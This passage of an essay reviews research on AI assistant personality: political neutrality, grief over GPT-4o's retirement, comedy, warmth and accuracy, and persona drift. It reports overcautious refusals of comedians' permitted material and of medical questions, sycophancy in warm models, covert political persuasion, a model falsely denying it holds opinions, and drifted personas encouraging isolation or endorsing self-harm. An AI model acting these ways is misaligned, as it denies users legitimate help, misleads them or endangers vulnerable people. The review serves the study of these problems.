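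Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those systems were trying to persuade, so the results are weak evidence about an assistant that gives its opinion in a sentence and moves on. But they show what could happen if a company, or a developer using its model, wanted to promote a cause.

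Hidden persuasion may be weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), an experiment with 3,160 participants, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. If this holds more generally, the value judgments in a balanced answer probably change few minds, and open advocacy is the greater danger. A 1-point shift across a whole electorate could still decide a close vote.

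*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) is less reassuring. Its experiments had people discuss political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. The biased models influenced people's opinions and decisions. People presumably had weaker views on the unfamiliar topics used in one experiment, which may partly explain the difference from the 2026 result. Recognizing the bias did not reduce its effect, though people who reported knowing more about AI were slightly less affected. Disclosing a model's slant may therefore not protect people from its influence, though it is still worth doing for the sake of honesty.

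The opinions an assistant gives might also be those of the company that made it. When users asked Grok 4 for its view in 2025, it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk had said. A company can also train an assistant to hold views that suit it, which would usually be harder to notice. Commercial pressure could cause a different problem. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so an assistant free to take political positions might become sycophantic and agree with whoever was asking.

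OpenAI's more principled reason is that forming opinions is part of a person's autonomy and that an assistant is meant to help humanity, "not to shape it". This supports giving people arguments instead of verdicts on political questions, but not refusing to discuss those questions, because people can't weigh arguments they never hear. It also doesn't justify evasiveness about films, ice cream or which of two essay drafts reads better.

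### Eight approximations of neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible, so they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to all the assistants on the market.

| Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose useful information |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | It can confuse users or imply a view |
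| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must define "reasonable", and answers get long |
| Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels it | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | The system answers everyone alike | It can't adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors the user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
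| System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Assistants with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers |

Uniform neutrality is the easiest to test. Fisher and colleagues define it as a system giving roughly the same answer to a question whatever information it has about the user. For example, the answer to "Where can I register to vote?" should be equally informative in a liberal state and a conservative one. But a system could pass this test and still be biased if it gave everyone the same slanted answer.

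Avoiding a question can easily imply a view, even though it is supposed to be neutral. A model asked what share of a budget should go to schools might give pupils' ages, which is useless. If it gives the current share instead, some readers may think it endorses that share.

Neutrality through diversity is the only approximation of neutrality that gives a reason to make individual assistants opinionated. It would need assistants with clearly different views, and users who knew what those views were. Fisher and colleagues note that most current models have a liberal bias, and later comparisons found the content of models' answers growing more alike, so a market of assistants with distinct views is some way off. Even in such a market, people might choose the assistant that agreed with them, as Hall also warns.

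Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" to help people choose. It would show a system's leanings in areas such as economic and social issues, and likely sources of bias in its training data and among the people who rated its answers. They don't specify who would write it. A government label might carry more authority than a company's own, but it would also give officials a say in what counts as bias.

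They also tested which approximations four models already used. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious, and was also cautious on questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers thought these questions deserved a direct answer, but Claude avoided 16.7% of them and gave several perspectives on another 68.8%. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labeling it on 20.8% of political opinion questions, compared with 8.1% for Llama 3.3.

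These are old models, and the result depends on labels assigned by GPT-4o, one of the four models. Two people who checked a sample agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. The researchers also had to choose the right response to each kind of question, and they call those choices subjective, so even a test of neutrality depends on deciding what is contested. Still, Claude's answers on human rights show that a habit of balance can extend to questions where few people would want it.

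### Declining to answer and claiming to have no view

An assistant that replies "I'd rather not take a side on this" tells the user that it is holding something back, but if it replies "I don't have any opinions on that", it makes a claim about itself that may be false. OpenAI accepts the second reply to a question about affirmative action. Its Model Spec also forbids the assistant to mislead users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding of the truth, unless explicitly instructed to.

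Whether a model can have opinions is a hard question, but users have a simpler one: whether its answers favor one side. When GPT-4 began telling people in 2023 that it had no personal opinions, its answers may still have favored the same side as before. Users couldn't tell from its replies, and a model's description of itself is poor evidence of how it behaves.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the assistant must pick a side in a debate or the user will be punished, and the assistant jokingly flips "an imaginary coin" that lands on yes. The joke is harmless if the coin is fair. A researcher could test this by asking the same question in 100 new conversations. A fair coin would give between 40 and 60 yeses about 95% of the time, so 90 yeses would suggest a bias. Since language models are bad at choosing randomly, this might only be a bias toward the word "yes", so the researcher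 would also have to reverse the question. If the answers then switched to no, the model would be favoring a side.

Anthropic's wording for Opus 5 refers to Claude's own views, which avoids a blanket denial that it has any. But when an assistant claims to have a view and keeps it secret, users may press for it and give it more weight than it deserves. The assistant would be more informative if it explained that its developer has asked it not to take sides on the topic.

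OpenAI already expects this kind of openness on a smaller matter. In another of its examples, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant has to say that it can't answer in miles before it gives the distance in kilometers, because OpenAI considers it misleading to give kilometers without explanation. By the same standard, an assistant told not to take sides on affirmative action should say so, instead of telling the user that it has no opinion.

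## What users lose when a personality changes

Users can lose something even when a new version is no blander than the old one. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-5 was friendlier than GPT-4o on everyday prompts, yet many people who had to switch felt they had lost a friend. Any change of manner can end a relationship, disrupt a way of working or take away a choice, even if the new manner is livelier. Only the loss of a funny or original partner depends on the new version being duller.

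### Grief after two updates

The best before-and-after evidence comes from a study by De Freitas and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. According to Boles, they analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's update removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority intervened, and ChatGPT's introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. The researchers classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded whether the writer expressed a loss or mentioned mental health.

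| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Mental-health terms in posts about attachment-related loss | about 20% | about 15% |

Sadness and anger about a loss also became more common on both forums, where users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum, which is unsurprising because people use that app mainly for close relationships. Replika's users also had no warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance.

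These are percentages of posts, and they can rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts on the ChatGPT forum were negative before the update. If the people who wrote those 200 then posted twice as often and everyone else carried on as before, 400 of 1,200 posts would be negative, which is 33%, the same as in the study. On the Replika forum, the unhappy users would have had to post about four times as often, which is harder to believe. A doubling of complaints would still mean that the update had upset people, but the figures don't show that another 13% of ChatGPT's users became unhappy.

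The mental-health figures are also easy to misread. They cover only posts that already expressed attachment-related loss, and they depend on terms such as "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope". Someone who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through depression could count the same way as someone who became depressed when it disappeared. De Freitas noted that the research is based on markers in language, not clinical assessments.

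The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* adds two findings about Replika. In one analysis of Reddit, the increase in negative posts lasted for close to a month. In a survey soon after the update, users who felt their chatbot's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. The survey doesn't establish which came first, since people who are already struggling may be quicker to notice a change in their companion, or mind it more.

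People in this position often get little sympathy. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, another review, reports that some users call it "murder" when developers alter a companion, and that researchers link these users' grief to a lack of social recognition. Friends may not see the bond as important, and there is no custom for marking its end. Some users try to restore the old personality by getting around the app's restrictions. Others move to another service or hold rituals in online forums.

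Users lose something when a chatbot's personality changes, even though nobody has died, and their loss doesn't depend on whether the chatbot had a mind. A person who talked to Replika every night about the day's troubles has lost that conversation, and may have nobody else to have it with.

### Work built around one model

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users protested on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% showed relational attachment, for example by describing GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% showed dependence on it as a tool, mostly for work. About 6% showed both. Most posts fit none of Lai's ten categories, but about two thirds of those that fit at least one showed attachment.

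People who depended on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built prompts and routines around them. One user, who called the model a partner in a creative business, described losing it without notice as a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative and less dependable on complex professional tasks. Some, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," objected mainly to its manner.

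A children's author who has spent six months writing stories about fungus-farming ants with GPT-4o would know how many puns it makes unless told otherwise, and which old chapter to paste in to keep the narrator's voice consistent. A more capable model may need quite different instructions, and standard tests of its abilities wouldn't measure the weeks the author spends finding them. This is probably the most temporary of the losses, because the author can learn the new model's habits too. But it will happen again with the next update, and ChatGPT's default model has changed several times since GPT-4o.

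### The right to choose

Many of the protesters also objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice, then checked whether those posts also used the language of rights, such as consent or having a say. About 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used such language, compared with 15% of the others. The figure rose to 52% among posts that called the change "forced" or "imposed", but that is only 16 of 31 posts. Expressions of grief showed no clear link to mentions of a loss of choice.

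Lai argues that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. The posts are consistent with that account but don't prove it, and Lai is cautious about claiming cause and effect. Someone who writes that a change was forced on them is already close to complaining about their rights, so the two kinds of wording may just express the same opinion. Still, it is useful for a company to distinguish the loss of a choice from the loss of a companion, because it can restore a choice more easily than it can console someone for a lost companion.

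OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, but this only partly restored their choice. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), Nick Turley of OpenAI confirmed in late September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. People who had chosen GPT-4o for comfort could lose it when they most wanted it. OpenAI did this for safety, sending some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer before it answers.

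### Eight months of protest

Wu collected 61,846 original posts that used the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, in 38 languages and from 6,270 accounts. Wu then used GPT-4o mini to sort them by the reasons and demands they contained. About 23,000 posts included an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. The table shows how often each main reason appeared in these posts, and a post could count toward two reasons.

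| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its manner and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

The relationship was the most common reason, though only just over a third of these posts mentioned it. Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's manner, the reason closest to personality, 42% also mentioned trust or the relationship, and only 11% gave no other reason. That may be why tests of single answers missed what these people valued.

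Users demanded more than the model's return. In 46% of the posts with demands, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in only 1% they asked for compensation or similar redress.

The classification is less certain than the sample size suggests. So far Wu has published checks for the reasons but not for the demands. In those checks, one human coder classified 200 posts, and agreement with the majority of five models was moderate to good for the six main reasons (kappa 0.52 to 0.80). The accounts also averaged almost ten posts each, so a fairly small group of campaigners may have written much of the material.

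Language makes a large difference too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours after the change. Attachment appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%). The English posts more often contained jokes, insults or criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the gap to culture, on the theory that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through their relationships.

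A gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance, but culture is only one possible explanation. The Japanese speakers who wrote about GPT-4o on X may have differed from the English speakers in age or how they used ChatGPT. Even for English, Naito's 38% is well above Lai's 27% for the same event. Such figures evidently depend a good deal on the search terms, the dates and what the researcher counts as attachment.

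### The users who didn't complain

All these studies rely on people who chose to write in public, and three of them focus on the dispute over GPT-4o. Someone who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had little reason to post under #Keep4o. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The 27% therefore doesn't measure what share of those users felt attached to the model.

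Reddit's general ChatGPT forum attracts a wider range of people, though they are still younger, more often male and better educated than the population as a whole. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for mental-health support, began to increase almost immediately after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. The timing suggests that people became attached to GPT-4o unusually easily, although some of the increase might have come from people hearing that others were using ChatGPT this way.

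Dai and colleagues also point out that people post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. Questions about basic use became less common on the forum even while ChatGPT kept growing. People probably don't post about ordinary satisfaction either, so a forum can fill with complaints about an update that most people like.

Estimates of how many people have something to lose vary widely. Dai and colleagues quote an OpenAI figure that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they use chatbots for personal matters, including relationship advice and social connection. Both could be right, because the first figure counts messages and the second counts people, including anyone who has asked for personal help only once. Neither figure measures how many users would grieve if a chatbot's personality changed.

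De Freitas expects the people who post to react more strongly than the average user. He suspects this is partly due to personal circumstances, such as having fewer friends offline, and partly due to the design of the apps. A company could learn much more by surveying a random sample of its users, including those who never post, before and after an update.

### Comedians with a bland writing partner

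A bland assistant is a practical problem for comedy writers. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) had 20 professional comedians spend about 45 minutes writing material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard in 2023. The comedians then rated the experience an average of 54.6 on an index of creative support, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

Many participants found the models useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a sketch, but had to write the jokes themselves. The material reminded one of "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Another thought that something made to suit everybody would probably be "nobody's favorite thing", and a default personality aimed at the middle of users' tastes has the same weakness.

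Refusals made the problem worse for some comedians than for others. One asked for help with a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, but the model did write a monologue from a white man's perspective when asked. A comedian who liked dark material said the model seemed to take it as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped writing. All of Mirowski and colleagues' participants already used AI in their work, so they weren't hostile to the technology.

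The study shows how a lack of humor hinders a writer, but not that assistants were once funnier. Its average scores were 50 in August 2023 and 60 in December, when participants used a wider range of models, and the difference wasn't significant. Some of the comedians thought that no model could ever match a human, because it has no life experience to draw on and can't sense how an audience is reacting.

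The models did better in later tests. Axios' *AI asks* (2025) reports research in which GPT-4o outperformed people at humor in text, though not in images, and a University of Southern California study in which nearly 70% of participants found ChatGPT's jokes funnier than people's. Live Science's *AI creates better and funnier memes than people, study shows* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o also had the advantage with images. The 98 raters scored its memes higher on average than those made by people, with or without AI help, but people made the funniest ones.

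A comedian cares more about the best joke than the average one, because the rest can be discarded. By that standard, people did better than GPT-4o in the meme experiment. But they also had more chances to produce the best meme, since they made 335 without AI and GPT-4o made 150.

It is harder to say whether GPT-5 was a worse comedy partner than GPT-4o. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, compared nine models, including GPT-5 but not GPT-4o. They warn that no language model they tried judged humor reliably by default, partly because some favored jokes by models from their own family. So they had the judge compare two jokes at a time and identify what made the winner work. They report that on difficult pairs, the judges agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another.

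*HumorGen* (2026) ranks 15 models on jokes about 50 news headlines. GPT-5 came first, winning 605 of its 699 comparisons, so there is little sign that OpenAI's newer model couldn't write jokes. But these tests ask for jokes, and a model that writes good ones on request can still never make one unprompted. When the default becomes more serious, a professional who knows what to ask for may lose little, but someone who simply enjoyed the occasional joke in an answer about train times no longer gets any.

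### Planning a trip, buying a phone and checking a diet

Most people want information from an assistant more often than they want comedy or companionship. Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) tested whether an assistant's personality matters for such tasks in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*. They gave GPT-4.1 three system prompts. The first made it energetic and sociable, the second made it methodical and careful, and the third specified no personality. Each of the 26 participants used all three versions, one to plan a trip to Turkey, one to choose a phone and one to check claims about a three-day detox diet. The table shows how much participants trusted each version and how willing they were to rely on it.

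| Task | Lively | Careful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Phone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Diet | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

The neutral version did best for the phone and worst for the other two tasks. Averaged over all three tasks, the lively and careful versions each scored 5.2 and the neutral version scored 5.0. A company that looked only at the averages could conclude that manner hardly matters and choose the plainest one, even though each manner suited a different task.

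The comments help explain the pattern. Follow-up questions seemed helpful to people planning a holiday but annoyed those who wanted a quick phone recommendation. One participant had expected "more technical dialogue, less emotions" from the lively version. People asking about diet wanted evidence and links to research.

These results need a larger test. Each score in the table comes from only eight or nine people, and most participants were young men with a background in computing. The pattern for trust was statistically significant (p = .037), but a similar one for the overall ratings was not quite significant (p = .051). The study also measured trust without checking whether the answers were trustworthy.

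Participants strongly liked the idea of choosing a style, and liked automatic adaptation almost as much. But they had just tried three styles, which most users never do. The small share of ChatGPT's answers that came from the Nerdy preset suggests that in practice people may not bother to choose a style. Automatic adaptation would avoid that problem but make the assistant's manner less consistent, and consistency was part of what GPT-4o's admirers valued.

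### Keeping old models available

Letting people keep the old version could prevent all these losses. OpenAI let paying users keep GPT-4o until February 2026. Lai recommends offering this option, along with archives and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. An author could then finish a book with the same assistant, and someone attached to a companion could choose when to leave.

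Keeping a model running costs money, because it needs safety work and computers on standby even when few people use it. Naito warns that an old model may have known weaknesses, and that a company afraid of a backlash may keep it in service too long. GPT-4o is an awkward case because families were suing OpenAI over the same warmth that other users wanted back. Wu notes that OpenAI counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. If OpenAI was right about the harm, every extra month of access to GPT-4o prolonged that harm for some people, though it spared others a loss.

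Naito's compromise is a short overlap between the old and new models, open to everyone, with a public record of what has changed. GPT-4o's history raises some doubt about whether an overlap makes parting easier. In Wu's data, posting was heaviest around the final retirement in February, after paying users had kept the model for six more months. The extra time may have deepened their attachment or just given the campaign time to organize. People who used those months to move on quietly wouldn't appear in the data.

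Advance notice is much cheaper. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese network Weibo about the shutdown of an AI agent, notes that the time between announcement and shutdown lets users save information, discuss substitutes and plan a move. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's retirement, which is enough time to copy old conversations but probably not to finish a long project such as a novel. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform has deliberately designed how a relationship with a chatbot should end.

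When an update disrupts a ChatGPT companion's behavior, some users write instructions to keep its personality stable, according to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. This can work for someone who thinks of a companion as a set of memories and habits, but not for someone who identifies it with the model itself, like the #Keep4o protester who wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

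In Claude's constitution, Anthropic commits to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it has deployed, except in extreme cases, for as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they have about future models. Anthropic presents these steps mainly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. They help users only indirectly, because users can't talk to a stored model until the company runs it again. But storage is cheap compared with running a model for the public, and it allows the company to reverse a retirement.

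A company could also publish the weights so that people could run an old model themselves. Long-term preservation or independent use appeared in only 3.5% of the #Keep4o posts that made a demand. Publishing the weights would protect users if the company later changed its mind, but the company could no longer correct or withdraw a model that turned out to be harmful.

Developers can often use dated versions of a model, which stay fixed while the version in the chat app changes. These could serve as a partial archive, but OpenAI didn't provide a dated version from GPT-4o's last months. According to Wu, the most recent is still the November 2024 version that Findeis and colleagues tested, and OpenAI withdrew the later, continually updated version from its API on February 17, 2026. Researchers outside OpenAI can therefore no longer run the model that people mourned in August 2025, or measure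 how its manner differed from GPT-5's.

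## Whether a plainer assistant is safer

Losing a warm or funny assistant might be worth it if the replacement did less harm, but that depends on which trait the company removed. Warmth can make a model less likely to contradict people, flattery can make people less considerate of others, and a political opinion repeated to millions can sway a vote, but a joke about ants has none of these effects. Stability, which means keeping the same character through a long or distressing conversation, is a separate trait that a lively assistant can have and a dull one can lack.

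### Warm models make more mistakes

The main evidence against warmth is a University of Oxford experiment, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The July 2025 preprint had a stronger title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked GPT-4o to make the 3,667 ChatGPT answers in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models, ranging from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the new answers.

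The original and warm versions answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher on all four tasks, by 7.4 percentage points on average. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same name (2026), most models label the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

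The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference, so the warm models weren't reacting to emotion in general. Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point increase in errors when users stated false beliefs. The warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when users stated no belief, so the false belief added about 4. The abstract's increases of 10 to 30 points presumably come from the worst-affected cases, since the averages are lower.

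Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

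In the most useful check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors. But GPT-4o and Qwen performed about as well as they had before the cold training, and only the largest Llama model improved slightly. A company that made an ordinary assistant plainer therefore couldn't count on fewer mistakes.

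The warm training may have taught the models to agree more as well as to sound friendlier. The rewritten answers used in training contained more empathy and informal language, but also more "validating language", and telling people that their feelings make sense is close to telling them they are right. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they don't know whether that would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

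The researchers also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt, without retraining the models. The effect was smaller and less consistent, but errors still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. If ChatGPT's Friendly preset works through similar instructions, it could carry some of the same risk. However, the models in the experiment had much simpler training than a commercial assistant, and real users may rarely ask a factual question while also stating a false belief and saying they are sad.

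### Was it warmth or retraining?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, objected that the Oxford experiment had no neutral control, meaning a model trained on the original answers with their tone unchanged. They added one. They used nearly ten times as many conversations from the same source and three small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows each model's average accuracy on the three sets of factual questions that both studies used.

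| Model | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Retraining lowered test scores by about 6 points on average whether or not the answers were warm, close to the 7.4-point drop that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between the long, varied training conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

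Both studies could be right about their own models. Small models seem to forget more during retraining, and the smallest Oxford model was the only one to lose general knowledge. The cold control used larger models, which kept their accuracy after the same kind of retraining. The test format may matter too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for two of the three sets, whereas the Oxford models wrote their answers, which gives a warm model more room to hedge. On the one set that required written answers in both studies, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen did 4 points worse than the neutral ones, but the warm DeepSeek did 9 points better. A neutral control on a large model would settle much of the dispute.

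Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the subject. They trained models to be direct about mathematics, firm with users who were wrong, professional about medicine, and warm only when someone wanted emotional support. On 125 questions that tested whether a model would contradict its own beliefs under pressure, these models were more honest than uniformly warm ones in all three model families. The gap ranged from 7 points for DeepSeek to 29 for Qwen. Training a model to be warm about everything does seem to do some harm, even if Ibrahim and colleagues overestimated how much.

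But changing the tone did little to reduce sycophancy. In a test where the model had to either agree with the user or not, Llama agreed 96.3% of the time before training and 90.4% after learning to vary its tone. GPT-4o-mini was tested with eight prompts, including some that told it to avoid emotional language or not to be sycophantic, and it still agreed 89% of the time under the most effective one. A company that wants less sycophancy therefore has to train against it directly.

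### Three OpenAI models and people in distress

Safety for someone who is upset depends on more than accuracy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested how GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models handled 14 scripted conversations, including one with a person considering suicide and one with a lonely retiree. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of each ten-turn conversation. Each model went through every conversation five times, which gave 2,100 answers. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on several measures.

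| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of all measures | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

The differences in crisis recognition and advice were statistically significant, but those in empathy and total score were not. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, was better at noticing danger. The most serious failure, which is not visible in the averages, came in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's crisis-recognition score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and it missed the danger at that stage in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more likely to say too much about what to do. When the user had panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice,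 while GPT-4o scored 9.68.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong to say the newer models had lost their empathy. Their experiment can't show that, because the system prompt told every model to "be warm", and a model that is cold by default may still do well when asked for warmth. The empathy scores were also too close to the maximum to differ much, with a median of 9 out of 10 for all three models. The experiment tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT and may not have the same manner.

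The scoring also needs an independent check. Keeman and Keeman disclose that the first author founded the company that runs the scoring platform. They did not have human experts rate the answers, though they were planning a study to compare the platform's scores with those of clinical psychologists.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that users felt a loss the scores didn't show because GPT-4o was more variable and people remembered its best moments. The data only weakly support this. GPT-4o was much more erratic than GPT-5-mini at recognizing crises, but its empathy varied only slightly more (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63), and o4-mini's varied most. Many users had also talked to GPT-4o for months, which ten scripted turns can't reproduce.

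If the study's scores are roughly right, a model can get much better at noticing danger while still sounding empathetic when asked to, so a company doesn't have to make its assistant cold to protect people in crisis. More caution doesn't always help, either. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of emotion to medical questions, an unmodified Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their questions.

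### Flattery, jokes and opinions

The case for removing flattery is the strongest, because users tend to trust flattery and so can't easily protect themselves from it. But making an assistant curt doesn't stop it from flattering users, and they may take its agreement more seriously because it doesn't seem eager to please.

There is much less evidence that humor is risky. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) gave one model 17 characters, drawn from film, television, philosophy and music, by changing only its description of who it was. The characters differed sharply in humor and tone, but all of them correctly answered the questions that had checkable answers. A skeptical character and an earnest one gave much the same advice about a friend's weak novel and a coworker who took credit for the user's work, though the skeptic added some self-protective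 steps, such as keeping evidence before going to a manager.

This was a small demonstration. Brennan and Cheong ran each question once per character, within one long conversation, and the characters often noticed that someone was testing them. They also created the characters with prompts, so the results don't show what would happen if a company trained a model to be funny. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a joke makes the facts around it less reliable.

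A joke can do harm when it comes at the wrong moment or is cruel to its target. The skeptical character handled the problem of timing sensibly by offering to drop its act if the user's trouble was real. Whether a joke is cruel depends on what it is about, as Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 showed, and a company can forbid cruel jokes while still letting its assistant be funny.

An assistant that holds back its opinions on contested political questions limits one company's influence over a great many people. On a medical question, however, a frank opinion may keep the user safe. The warm models in the Oxford study failed most often when they should have contradicted someone. An assistant trained to hold back its views would be blander, and if it also became slower to say "that's wrong", it would be more dangerous.

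### Drifting out of character

Even an assistant with a suitable default personality can lose it partway through a conversation. To study this, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models play 275 characters, including a consultant, a comedian and a ghost. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, and averaged them for each character and for the model's default personality. They then subtracted the average across characters from the default average to get a direction they call the assistant axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default personality at any moment.

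Lu and colleagues then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual character while helping with code or writing, but drifted from it when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them about whether they were conscious. In one conversation, Qwen promised to be with an increasingly isolated user forever and didn't encourage contact with anyone else. In another, Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

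To test whether a model is more likely to cause harm when it drifts from its usual character, the researchers had it play various characters and gave it harmful requests. The model's position on the axis correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for between 15% and 27% of the variation. The model very rarely gave a harmful answer when it was close to its usual character.

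A character's distance from a model's usual one is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual character, but only the demon was much more likely to give harmful answers. "Flippant", "sarcastic" and "irreverent" were among the traits least like Llama's usual character, and the comedian was one of the characters furthest from Qwen's, but that distance doesn't show that a blander assistant would be safer.

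The comparison also mixes two effects of post-training, which made these models businesslike and made them refuse harmful requests. A character whose manner differs from the default is therefore also likely to refuse less. If a company had trained a witty assistant to refuse the same requests, wit would presumably lie near the safe end of the axis. Lu and colleagues couldn't check this because they tested only models with a fairly sober default, none of them a leading commercial model.

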